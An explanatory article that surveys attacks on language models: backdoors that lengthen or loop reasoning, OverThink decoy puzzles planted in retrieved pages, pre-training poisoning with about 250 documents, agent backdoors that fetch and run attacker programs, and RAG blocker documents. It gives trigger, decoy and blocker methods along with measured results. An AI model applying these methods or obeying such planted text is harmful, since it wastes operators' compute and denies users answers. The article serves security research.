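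The claim that answers stay correct has weaker support. It mostly holds for the two largest models, whose accuracy moved by less than 8 points in the main tests. With the longer padding, however, the triggered accuracy of two small models on GSM8K differed from the clean figure by 82 and 86 points. Under the formula in the paper's appendix, these would be improvements, but they are probably drops, because models that ought to solve such questions anyway are unlikely to improve that much. Even the better figures are rough, since each setting used only 15 questions and Liu and colleagues removed outliers and degenerate outputs before calculating the results.

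Liu and colleagues wasted more tokens with a cruder method, which repeated the real reasoning several times within each poisoned sample and joined the repetitions with phrases about re-evaluating it. On MATH-500, three repetitions made the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning 1.7 times as long and six made it 2.8 times as long, but nine made it 37 times as long. The jump suggests that the model learned to loop instead of copying a fixed number of repetitions, much as repetitive patterns in P-DoS led to more repetition. The repeated text is easier to recognise than the polished padding.

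### A model that keeps changing its mind

A model poisoned with BadReasoner or BadThink still finishes its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues designed their Deadlock attack, released in October 2025, to keep the model from finishing. Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "But" when they reconsider a step, and a model that did so after every step would never reach a conclusion.

Before a model processes a token, it converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Zhang and colleagues searched for an embedding that would make the model hesitate over any question that followed. They took worked solutions and located the n punctuation marks at which a reasoning step might end. They then adjusted the embedding to maximise

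J = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / n

where Pᵢ is the average probability that the model gives to the hesitation words immediately after the i-th mark. The search used 20 hard problems from MATH-500 and left the model's weights alone.

Deadlock makes another token more likely at the points where the reasoning could end, whereas P-DoS makes EOS less likely everywhere. The probability of that token has to get close to 1 to make the reasoning much longer. Suppose that a model reconsiders with probability r each time it could conclude, and that each reconsideration takes 40 tokens. The average number of extra rounds is r / (1 − r), which is one round (40 tokens) at r = 0.5 and 99 rounds (almost 4,000 tokens) at r = 0.99.

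Zhang and colleagues first tested the embedding on R1-Llama, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, with 50 GSM8K questions and a cap of 4,000 tokens. Every answer reached the cap, compared with 2% normally. The average time rose from 26 seconds to 103 seconds.

However, an attacker who can only type text cannot enter an arbitrary list of numbers. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the embedding with that of the nearest real token, the attack stopped working because even that token was too far away. They got around this by writing the embedding into the model's embedding table as the entry for a chosen trigger, so that anyone who typed the trigger would set off the attack. They report that it succeeded every time on four reasoning models, including small ones from Microsoft and NVIDIA, across three test sets. They counted an attack as successful if the answer reached the maximum length,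 so "perpetual" reasoning is extrapolated from answers that were cut off at that limit.

Deadlock is a backdoor, but it isn't training-data poisoning in the strict sense, because the attacker has to edit the finished model and couldn't do this just by contributing data. The edit has little effect on requests without the trigger, since the model looks up the altered entry only when the trigger appears. The main advantage of attacking the reasoning is that users may not notice, but they will notice Deadlock, because a model that never stops reasoning never answers.

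### Puzzles hidden in retrieved text

An attacker without access to the model can add extra work to the text it reads. In OverThink, which Kumar and colleagues released in February 2025 and later revised heavily, the attacker takes a web page or document that an application will retrieve and adds a decoy problem and a reason to solve it first. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning, then answers the user's question from the rest of the text.

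Kumar and colleagues frame this as an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the planted text that produces the most reasoning tokens on average without changing the answer much or causing tools that detect malicious instructions to flag the page.

The choice of decoy problem strongly affects how long a model reasons, but difficulty for humans is a poor guide to which decoys work best. Simple Sudoku took an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens across o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Markov decision processes, which involve working out the long-run value of choices as a system moves between states, came second with 14,932. Problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took 8,923, and questions on quantum physics took only 1,464. Kumar and colleagues think that the best decoys have many small steps that the model can check, because each failed check makes it try again. Problems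 that a model cannot check prompt fewer retries.

The attacker can then improve a decoy automatically. They give a language model a few of the best decoys so far, ask it for variants, and keep those that produce the longest reasoning. Since the length of the reasoning varies each time the same prompt is run, the attacker has to divide test runs between retesting good decoys and trying new ones. A decoy can be generic enough to fit any page, or it can match the subject of a particular page.

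The wording of the surrounding instructions and the complexity of the decoy problem also affect whether the attack works. With one wording, a model flagged the problem as unrelated to the question and as possible manipulation, then ignored it. With an overly complicated decoy, a model treated the full solution as too long to work through and simply assumed that the results were correct.

### How large is the OverThink effect?

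The first version of the paper reported an 18-fold increase for o1 on FreshQA, based on five questions, and a 46-fold increase on SQuAD. The current revision, which cites web pages accessed in August 2026, reports a 27-fold increase on FreshQA and adds a 12-fold increase on a third test set, MuSR. FreshQA pairs factual questions with whole Wikipedia articles, while SQuAD pairs them with short extracts. MuSR contains stories that require deduction, such as murder mysteries.

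| Test set | Largest increase | Model | Reasoning tokens, before and after | Questions | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 27 times | GPT-5 | 640 to 15,500 | 50 | Optimised, matched to the page |
| SQuAD | 46 times | o1 | 162 to 7,435 | 100 | Generic |
| MuSR, object placement | 12 times | o4-mini | 290 to 3,530 | 150 across three tasks | Generic |

The FreshQA figure is slightly too high, because an increase from 640 tokens to 15,500 is about 24-fold. Kumar and colleagues seem to have divided by 560, GPT-5's baseline in a separate test with 100 questions.

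The three ratios also depend more on the questions than on the attack. The generic decoy brought o1 to between 7,150 and 7,710 reasoning tokens on all five tasks, yet the increase ranged from 6 to 46 times. The ratio was highest where the original question needed almost no reasoning. The absolute increase is more useful for estimating costs, with about 340 planted tokens producing some 6,400 to 7,300 extra reasoning tokens.

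The cost of a request rises by less than these ratios suggest, because operators also pay for input tokens. Kumar and colleagues quote o1-pro prices at which an output token costs four times as much as an input token. At that ratio, their token counts for o1 imply that an attack makes a SQuAD question about 33 times as expensive, but a FreshQA question only about 3.7 times as expensive, even though its reasoning grew 13-fold. The increase is smaller for FreshQA because the articles in the input already make a normal request expensive. Real applications often retrieve long pages, so their cost increases may be closer to FreshQA's.

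The attack usually didn't make answers less accurate. On FreshQA, o1 was right 95% of the time with the decoy and 91% without it. Exceptions included Claude 3.7, whose accuracy fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries. In the GPT-5 test with the largest increase on FreshQA, accuracy stayed at 86%, but the score for keeping the decoy out of the answer fell from 100% to 90%. This makes the strongest version of the attack easier for users to notice.

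An attacker can prepare decoys on one model and use them on another. In an early test, decoys developed on o1 lengthened DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than decoys developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Decoys developed on the smaller o1-mini lengthened o1's reasoning only threefold.

Liu and colleagues found OverThink far less reliable than their own attack, BadThink. On a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, OverThink more than doubled the usual reasoning length in 20% of runs, compared with 94% for BadThink. But they were testing a rival to their own attack, and they attached the decoy to a mathematics problem instead of a retrieved page. OverThink may still be weak against some models. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the generic decoy at most doubled the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MuSR.

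### Reasoning models released in 2026

The three backdoor studies used small open models from 2024 and 2025, so the best evidence on newer systems comes from the revised OverThink paper. Kumar and colleagues tested the generic decoy on successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic, up to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. They conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. Under attack, Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7, released in February 2025.

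For OpenAI's models, the data support this. Both o3-mini and GPT-5 used about 560 reasoning tokens on normal FreshQA questions. Under attack, o3-mini used 2,180 and GPT-5 used 3,610. The Claude comparison is weaker because it uses only token counts under attack, and a newer model may reason longer about everything. Either way, the attack still works on a 2026 model, and higher prices make it more expensive for the victim. At the $50 per million tokens that Kumar and colleagues quote for Fable 5, its 3,900 tokens cost about 20 cents, while GPT-5's 3,610 cost less than 4 cents.

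Images had a smaller effect. Kumar and colleagues asked simple questions about pictures of everyday objects and added distracting details, such as text in another language, to half the pictures. Reasoning grew 1.5-fold in Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.7-fold in Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, but they tested only 15 pictures with the distractions and 15 without. Planted files also led coding agents to solve decoy problems, which increased reasoning nearly 13-fold in one case.

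### Access, effect, visibility and cost

The table compares the four attacks. The load column shows how much a service's total output would grow if 1% of its requests were attacked, calculated the same way as for P-DoS earlier, from one measured example of each attack.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Measured example | Extra load at 1% of requests | What the user sees | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
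| BadReasoner | Published weights, or many fine-tuning samples | 130 to 458 tokens | 2.5% | Correct answer, slight delay | Whoever runs the model |
| BadThink | Some fine-tuning samples | 300 to 10,000 tokens | 32% | Wait of minutes, sometimes a wrong answer | Whoever runs the model, or customers billed by the token |
| Deadlock | Published weights | 921 to 4,000 tokens (the cap) | 3% | Probably no answer | Whoever runs the model |
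| OverThink | A page or document that the application retrieves | 638 to 7,214 tokens, including the answer | 10% | Usually a correct answer, late | The application that calls the model |

Deadlock's figure depends on the cap. With a cap of 16,384 tokens and the same normal length, the extra load would be about 17%.

OverThink needs the least access, and ordinary users activate it when their questions lead the application to the planted page. BadReasoner and Deadlock normally require the attacker to send the triggers, so limits on each account can contain them. BadThink falls between these cases because innocent users could send its trigger by using a shared prompt template.

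The harm depends on how the victim gets its computing. A company that runs a backdoored model on its own processors has already paid for them, so it first loses capacity, and its other users wait longer. A company that rents a model by the token can leave capacity to the provider but gets a larger bill. Kumar and colleagues note that users of chatbots and assistants usually have free or flat-rate access, so they pay nothing extra and have little reason to report a correct answer that arrived late.

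## How few pre-training documents can make a model produce gibberish?

In the largest of the experiments since 2024, 250 documents were enough to make models with up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish after a trigger, even though pre-training dilutes planted text among billions or trillions of tokens. The researchers tested those models before post-training, so it is less certain that so few documents would affect a finished assistant. The experiments suggest that, at least for a simple attack, an attacker doesn't have to supply a fixed percentage of the training tokens, so poisoning may not get harder as models grow.

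### Chats with random answers

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) reported the first such experiments in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They planted backdoors in pre-training data and checked whether these survived post-training. For denial of service, they wrote short simulated chats in which the user's message contains a trigger and the assistant replies with 256 bytes of random Unicode characters. Because every reply is different, memorising one doesn't help the model predict the next, but the model can learn that almost any character may follow the trigger.

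The attacker in this scenario knows nothing about the developer's methods. Chat assistants separate the user's messages from the assistant's with special markers, which differ from model to model. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the chats in the formats of five existing models, none of which matched the format of their own chatbots. They also scattered the chats at random through the training data, since an attacker can't choose when a model will be trained on them.

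The researchers trained five models, ranging from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from an open text collection. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful conversations and safe replies to harmful requests. Finally, they applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely. None of the post-training data was poisoned.

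To identify gibberish, they had another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, compute the perplexity of each answer. If that model gives the N tokens of an answer the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N)

Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100, which is the perplexity of an answer whose tokens all have a probability of 1%. This threshold is fairly strict, so a few odd words don't make an answer count as gibberish. If nine tokens in ten have a probability of 0.5 and the tenth has a probability of one in a million, the perplexity is only about 7.

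When the poison made up 0.1% of the training data, the finished chatbots answered almost every triggered prompt with gibberish. Without the trigger, they produced no more gibberish than unpoisoned models. Zhang and colleagues then reduced the poison tenfold at a time:

| Share of training data | Poisoned tokens | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Gibberish on almost every triggered prompt |
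| 0.01% | 10 million | About the same |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Still a clear effect |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |

Gibberish was the easiest of the four behaviours to plant. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, models also learned to repeat their confidential instructions after a trigger, and to favour chosen products or false facts without one. A backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests failed, as the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones after post-training. However, its trigger often made their output incoherent, probably because disrupting output takes less training than steering it towards a coherent answer.

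Zhang and colleagues suggest that a publisher could use the gibberish attack to protect its copyright. The publisher would put the trigger on its own web pages, so that any poisoned model that retrieved them would be unable to write anything useful from them. To do this, the publisher would first have to get the poison into the model's training data.

The models in these experiments saw only about 5% of the full text collection, so they were less thoroughly trained than released models. All five trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a given percentage of poison always meant the same number of poisoned tokens. The results therefore could not show whether the percentage or the number mattered.

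### 250 documents at every size

The distinction matters because developers usually train larger models on more text. Chinchilla scaling, a common rule of thumb, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with 13 billion parameters needs about 22 times as much text as one with 600 million. If the percentage of poisoned text determined whether an attack succeeded, attacking the larger model would also take about 22 times as much poisoned text.

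Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and datasets. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on the recommended amount of text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, making eight combinations of model and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and repeated each training run with three random seeds, producing 72 models in total.

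Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. To test a model, Souly and colleagues gave it the openings of documents it had not seen, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of its continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably garbled at that point.

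The attack succeeded on every combination of model and dataset with 250 documents, but on none with 100. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. (This is more than the random passages would suggest, probably because the models' own vocabulary splits random characters into more pieces.) The share of the training data is therefore

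250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% for the 600-million-parameter model

420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model

If success had depended on the percentage of poisoned text in the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to match the smallest. The failures with 100 documents are stronger evidence that the percentage did not determine success. In the smallest dataset, of 6 billion tokens, 100 documents made up 0.0028% of the text and had too little effect, but 250 documents worked on the largest model even though their share was 17 times smaller.

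"Near-constant" is a fair but imprecise description. Souly and colleagues tested only three numbers of poisoned documents (100, 250 and 500), so the minimum at each model size could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could differ by a factor of up to 2.5 between sizes. Measurements during training narrow this down somewhat. Because the poison was spread evenly, models that had completed the same fraction of their training had seen the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text. The backdoor took hold after a similar fraction of training at all sizes, and the agreement was closest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

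### Why the number matters more than the percentage

The likely explanation is that clean text does little to undo the poisoning because it contains no examples of the trigger followed by sensible text. A model updates its weights after each batch, a group of samples processed together. A batch containing a poisoned document strengthens the link between the trigger and gibberish, and other batches may weaken it only as a side effect of learning other things. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which could make up for any dilution.

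They tested how the mixture of poisoned and clean data affected the attack in experiments that took less compute, using Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published versions from many stages of training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which makes the model switch from English to German. Poison appeared in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch, and made up 10%, 25% or 50% of those batches. For a given share, success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, regardless of how many clean batches came between them.

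When each batch contained more poisoned samples, the model had to see more of them in total for the attack to work. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour, and putting more poisoned samples in each batch provides fewer updates per sample. This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker, whose documents would be scattered through a huge dataset.

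The timing of the poison made little difference in pre-training. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end, and trained them on batches containing only poison. At the same learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, all three learned the backdoor within four batches. Four batches contain about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. The behaviour and training settings differed, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But the figure of 250 clearly isn't universal, as it applies to one simple behaviour and to documents spread across a whole training run.

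The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's commercial service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger, with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, the attack reached a success rate above 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. A hundredfold increase in data therefore adds only about five examples. The formula puts the numbers themselves too low, given the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues report, and they warn that other formulas could fit as well. Only the slow growth is worth relying on.

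The training settings mattered much more than the size of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo sixteenfold, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. Order also mattered in fine-tuning, unlike in the Pythia tests. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, poisoned examples worked best when they were scattered through the training data. Placing them at the beginning mostly failed, because training on the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Placing them at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but not if the rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

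In an earlier fine-tuning attack, Gao and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the Alpaca dataset, or about 52 examples. The pre-training results suggest that the number of examples may be a better guide than the percentage to what an attacker would need in a larger dataset. This is a guess, because Gao and colleagues didn't vary the size of the dataset for that attack.

Making a model worse at everything, without a trigger, would be harder because every clean document would counteract the poison. The percentage of poisoned data probably matters more in that case. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies this kind of damage. It sets the amount of random or language-switching poison as a share of all tokens and measures how well the model predicts clean text.

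### How well do the two studies agree?

By percentage, the attack of Souly and colleagues looks about six times as efficient as the smallest one that clearly worked for Zhang and colleagues (0.00016% against 0.001%). Much of this difference comes from the larger dataset. Measured in tokens, the gap is only a factor of 2.4, and the results of the two studies fit together well:

| Poisoned tokens | Source | Result |
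|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001% | No clear effect after post-training |
| 168,000 | Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | Failed before post-training |
| 420,000 | Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | Worked before post-training |
| 840,000 | Souly and colleagues, 500 documents | Worked before post-training |
| 1 million | Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | Worked after post-training |

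The neat order is probably partly luck, because the documents were so different. Zhang and colleagues used short chats. If each chat was 400 tokens long, which is only a guess, a million tokens would be 2,500 chats, ten times the number of documents Souly and colleagues needed. It isn't clear whether the attack depends on the number of documents or the number of tokens, because neither study varied the length of the documents while keeping their number fixed.

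The two teams also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues counted a request as failed if the answer exceeded a fixed perplexity, and reported the share that failed. Souly and colleagues averaged the increase in perplexity over 300 prompts. An average increase of 200 could mean that every continuation was garbled, or that some were extremely garbled and others were fine. The average shows that the backdoor exists, but an operator can't use it to work out how many triggered requests would fail.

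### A replication in a longer training run

The two studies share two authors, Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini, so a replication by another team is useful. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) provided one in *Train Once, Answer All*, which tested a way to save money on research by running ten unrelated experiments in a single training run. They assumed that small changes to different parts of the data would not interfere with each other. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens.

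One of the ten experiments repeated the gibberish attack with a new trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.01%, using Zhang and colleagues' code to generate the poison. The trigger greatly increased the share of gibberish, and without it the model behaved much like an unpoisoned one. In the same run, a second backdoor with its own trigger made the model repeat its prompt.

The replication extends the finding to a newer family of models and a different text collection. The model also trained on seven times as many tokens as Chinchilla scaling recommends, which partly addresses the concern that the original models had trained too briefly. But the poison made up 0.01% of the 210 billion training tokens, or 21 million tokens, which is 50 times as much as Souly and colleagues used in their runs with 250 documents. Bordt and Pawelczyk confirmed that the attack works, but not that it works with as little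 poison as Souly and colleagues used. They also tested the model without any safety training.

### Does the backdoor survive post-training?

Souly and colleagues state that they did not assess whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. Some later descriptions of the work are less clear about this limitation.

In a small test on the German backdoor, they treated German answers as a stand-in for harmful ones. They fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the backdoor in fine-tuning, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%. However, these examples directly taught the models not to answer in German. Ordinary post-training doesn't include comparable examples that teach models not to write gibberish, so the test provides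 little evidence about whether a gibberish backdoor would survive.

The same reasoning may explain why Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish survived when compliance with harmful requests did not. Safety training consists largely of harmful requests paired with safe answers, which counteract a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests, even if the trigger never appears in the training data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set produced a backdoor that worked on over 90% of triggered prompts, but a later round of clean DPO on safety data deactivated it. That backdoor was introduced during fine-tuning, though, and one introduced during pre-training might behave differently.

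The most thorough tests of whether a backdoor survives later training appeared in October 2026, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor more dangerous than denial of service in agents that write commands for a computer to execute. The trigger was meant to make an agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which up to 0.1% were poison. All the later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check automatically.

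Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poison. Simulated chats showed an assistant responding to the trigger with the command, much as in Zhang and colleagues' work. Plain documents, such as manuals and forum answers, presented the connection between trigger and command as fact. They also compared two triggers. One was a rare string, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was file paths containing a company's name, which could appear in that company's work anyway. The table shows the share of prompts on which the finished agent wrote the command at least once in 32 tries, with 0.1% poison.

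| Trigger and poison | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, plain documents | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File path, simulated chats | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, plain documents | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, simulated chats | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look stronger than it would be on a single request. With one try, the best result falls from 92.7% to 50.9%, and the result for the rare string falls from 10.5% to 1.8%. Results also varied a lot between training runs. For the rare string and plain documents at 4 billion parameters, they ranged from 3.8% to 20%.

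Even so, later training didn't remove the backdoor, and the attack worked more often after fine-tuning. With the file path and plain documents, its success rate on the largest model rose from 30.2% after pre-training to 92.0% after fine-tuning, then hardly changed. Hu and colleagues explain that a model that has only been pre-trained hasn't yet learned the chat format their test used. Testing right after pre-training can therefore miss a backdoor that will appear later, as well as detect one that won't last.

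It is surprising that the simulated chats worked so poorly, since the same approach with the same 0.1% of poison produced gibberish almost every time for Zhang and colleagues. Much of the difference is probably due to the behaviour being taught, since any nonsense counts as gibberish, whereas the agent's command has to contain the right address and instructions. The two teams also used different models and post-training, so their results can't isolate the cause. Hu and colleagues did not test gibberish, and it's an open question whether plain documents describing the behaviour would teach it more effectively than chats.

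Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts of poison on the largest model, using the rare string and plain documents. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the finished agent wrote the command on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, and never on the same prompts without the trigger. The poison came to about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. The backdoor survived, but too weakly for an attacker to rely on much. The exact figures are unreliable, because the result comes from a single training run and twenty times as much poison gave only 0.8%.

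The best evidence that a gibberish attack can survive post-training is still Zhang and colleagues' result, which used a million tokens of poison. None of these studies put a model poisoned with 250 gibberish documents through full post-training.

### Beyond 13 billion parameters

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because larger datasets give an attacker more places to plant text while the amount required stays almost the same. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that the attack did not get harder in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that these models are much smaller than frontier models. It also warns against assuming that 250 documents could plant a behavior more complex than producing gibberish, such as a rule for stealing data.

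If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the same 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up 0.0000028% of the data, a share 58 times smaller than in the largest experiment. The share varied by a factor of 43 across all the models that Souly and colleagues trained, so applying their result to such a model means extrapolating further than the whole range they tested. An increase in the number of poisoned documents needed that was too slow to detect between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens could add up by 15 trillion, although it would have to be much faster than the trend in the fine-tuning experiments to make the attack impractical.

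The evidence on whether larger models retain backdoors better is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that survival increased with size in the conditions where the backdoor worked at all, but their largest model had only 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between size and the gibberish attack. In a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues, backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but those backdoors did not come from pre-training. Commercial developers may also add stages that none of these experiments included, such as mid-training, in which a model sees a larger share of high-quality text after the main part of pre-training. Hu and colleagues say its effect on poison is unknown.

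The experiments also start with the poison already in the dataset, so they don't test whether an attacker could get it there. Hu and colleagues cite *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that planted text can get through realistic web-crawl pipelines. But long runs of random characters are easier for a filter to spot than ordinary prose.

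An attacker who types a rare trigger string into a chatbot spoils only their own conversation, so they would still have to get the trigger into other people's requests. They might avoid this problem by using file paths as triggers, as Hu and colleagues did, so that ordinary text from a chosen company's own systems makes the model produce gibberish for that company alone. Hu and colleagues' results make this plausible, but they tested this only with commands.

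## How can a planted document stop a retrieval system from answering?

A single planted document can stop a retrieval system from answering a chosen question, even though the database still contains documents that answer it. In tests on small open models from 2023 and 2024, the best method blocked answers to about half to nine-tenths of the target questions, depending on the model and the database.

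### One question, before and after

Suppose a travel site runs a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) assistant on guests' reviews, and someone asks whether a certain seaside hotel is noisy at night. The system works in five steps:

1. Before anyone asks anything, an embedding model converts each review into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
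2. When the question arrives, the system converts it into a vector too.
3. It compares the question's vector q with each review's vector d. A common measure is cosine similarity, (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₘdₘ) / (|q| × |d|), which is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction.
4. It takes the k most similar reviews, often five, and puts them in the prompt with the question.
5. The language model writes an answer based on those reviews.

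The hotel's owner wants to keep complaints out of the answer. The owner can't delete other people's reviews but can post one that opens with the guest's exact question and continues with text that leads the model to decline to answer. The similarity scores in this table are invented.

| Stage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews retrieved | Five genuine ones, scoring 0.74, 0.71, 0.69, 0.66 and 0.62 | The planted one, scoring 0.88, and the four best genuine ones |
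| What the prompt contains | Three complaints about street noise | The same three complaints, plus the planted text |
| Answer | Several guests found the street noisy | The reviews don't give enough information |

The planted review has to rank in the top five to reach the model, and it then has to outweigh four genuine reviews that still answer the question. The system's instructions may help the attacker, because RAG developers often tell the model to say it doesn't know when the documents are insufficient.

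### Building a blocker document

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, called this kind of attack jamming and the planted text a blocker document. Their attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly and query the system. The attacker doesn't know which language model or embedding model the system uses, or how many documents it retrieves, but knows the exact wording of the target question. Knowing the wording is realistic when, for example, a company uses the same questionnaire every time it queries its files.

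The first part of a blocker document secures retrieval and is simply a copy of the question. This put over 97% of blockers among the five retrieved documents, and none of them turned up for a different question. For the second part, which induces the non-answer, Shafran and colleagues compared three methods:

- An explicit instruction tells the model to ignore the other documents and give a particular refusal.
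- Another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, writes a short passage that makes the question look unanswerable. It gets up to ten tries.
- Black-box optimisation searches for a string of tokens that produces the refusal, using only the system's visible answers.

The optimisation starts with 50 filler tokens. In each round, it picks one position at random and tries 32 replacement tokens there. It puts each version of the document in the database, asks the question, and uses the attacker's own embedding model to measure how close the answer is in meaning to the desired refusal. It keeps the version with the closest answer for the next round. About 78% of the filler tokens never changed, so the optimisation replaced only about 11 of them.

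The search took 160 rounds on average, or about 5,000 versions of each document. In the laboratory this took around 20 minutes for the smaller models, but a real attacker would have to wait for the system to index each version. If a site updated its index every hour, 5,000 edits would take about seven months. An attacker could run the search on a private copy of the system instead, but would then have to guess which language model the real system uses.

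The attacker also chooses what kind of refusal to aim for. Shafran and colleagues tried three, where the stated reason is that the model lacks information, that an answer could encourage harm, or that an answer would be false or misleading. They argue that refusals are harder to spot than wrong answers, because models often refuse questions even without an attack and a refusal contains no claim to check.

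### Counting only the questions that had answers

A jamming rate means little unless the system could answer the questions in the first place. Shafran and colleagues therefore asked every question before and after planting the document and calculated

jamming rate = questions answered before but not after / questions answered before

Excluding questions that the model failed to answer before the attack can substantially lower the measured success rate. With one database and retriever, Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer 51 of 100 questions before any attack. The optimised blockers then jammed 67% of the other 49, or about 33 questions. If all 100 counted and the 51 stayed unanswered, the attack's success rate would appear to be 84%, but 51 percentage points of that would come from questions that went unanswered without an attack.

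It is also difficult to tell whether a response answers the question. Models refuse in so many ways that a search for set phrases misses some refusals. Comparing the response's meaning with those of the original answer and the refusal the attacker wanted doesn't work well either. One jammed response about a television series was much more similar to the original answer (0.78) than to the intended refusal (0.34), because it discussed the series at length before declining to say how many seasons there were.

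Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to judge whether each response answered the question, correctly or not. They also searched the responses for the words "I don't know". In a manual check of over a hundred responses, GPT-4 Turbo's judgments matched a person's more than 90% of the time. In one error, it classified a response naming Bach as the greatest English baroque composer as a failure to answer. Errors like this make small differences between jamming rates unreliable.

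### How often does jamming work?

The main experiments used two databases, Natural Questions (NQ), with 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and MS MARCO, with 8.8 million web documents. Shafran and colleagues sampled 100 questions from each and tested two retrievers, GTR-base and Contriever, with six small and medium-sized open models. The table shows the jamming rates with Contriever when the attacker wanted the model to say it lacked information.

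| Model | NQ, instruction | NQ, written by GPT-4 Turbo | NQ, optimised | MS MARCO, instruction | MS MARCO, written by GPT-4 Turbo | MS MARCO, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 87% | 47% | 61% | 75% | 42% | 65% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87% | 47% | 60% | 79% | 49% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 53% | 67% | 56% | 32% | 53% |
| Vicuna 7B | 77% | 28% | 45% | 68% | 27% | 52% |
| Vicuna 13B | 86% | 20% | 50% | 71% | 21% | 41% |
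| Mistral 7B | 82% | 29% | 34% | 68% | 25% | 38% |

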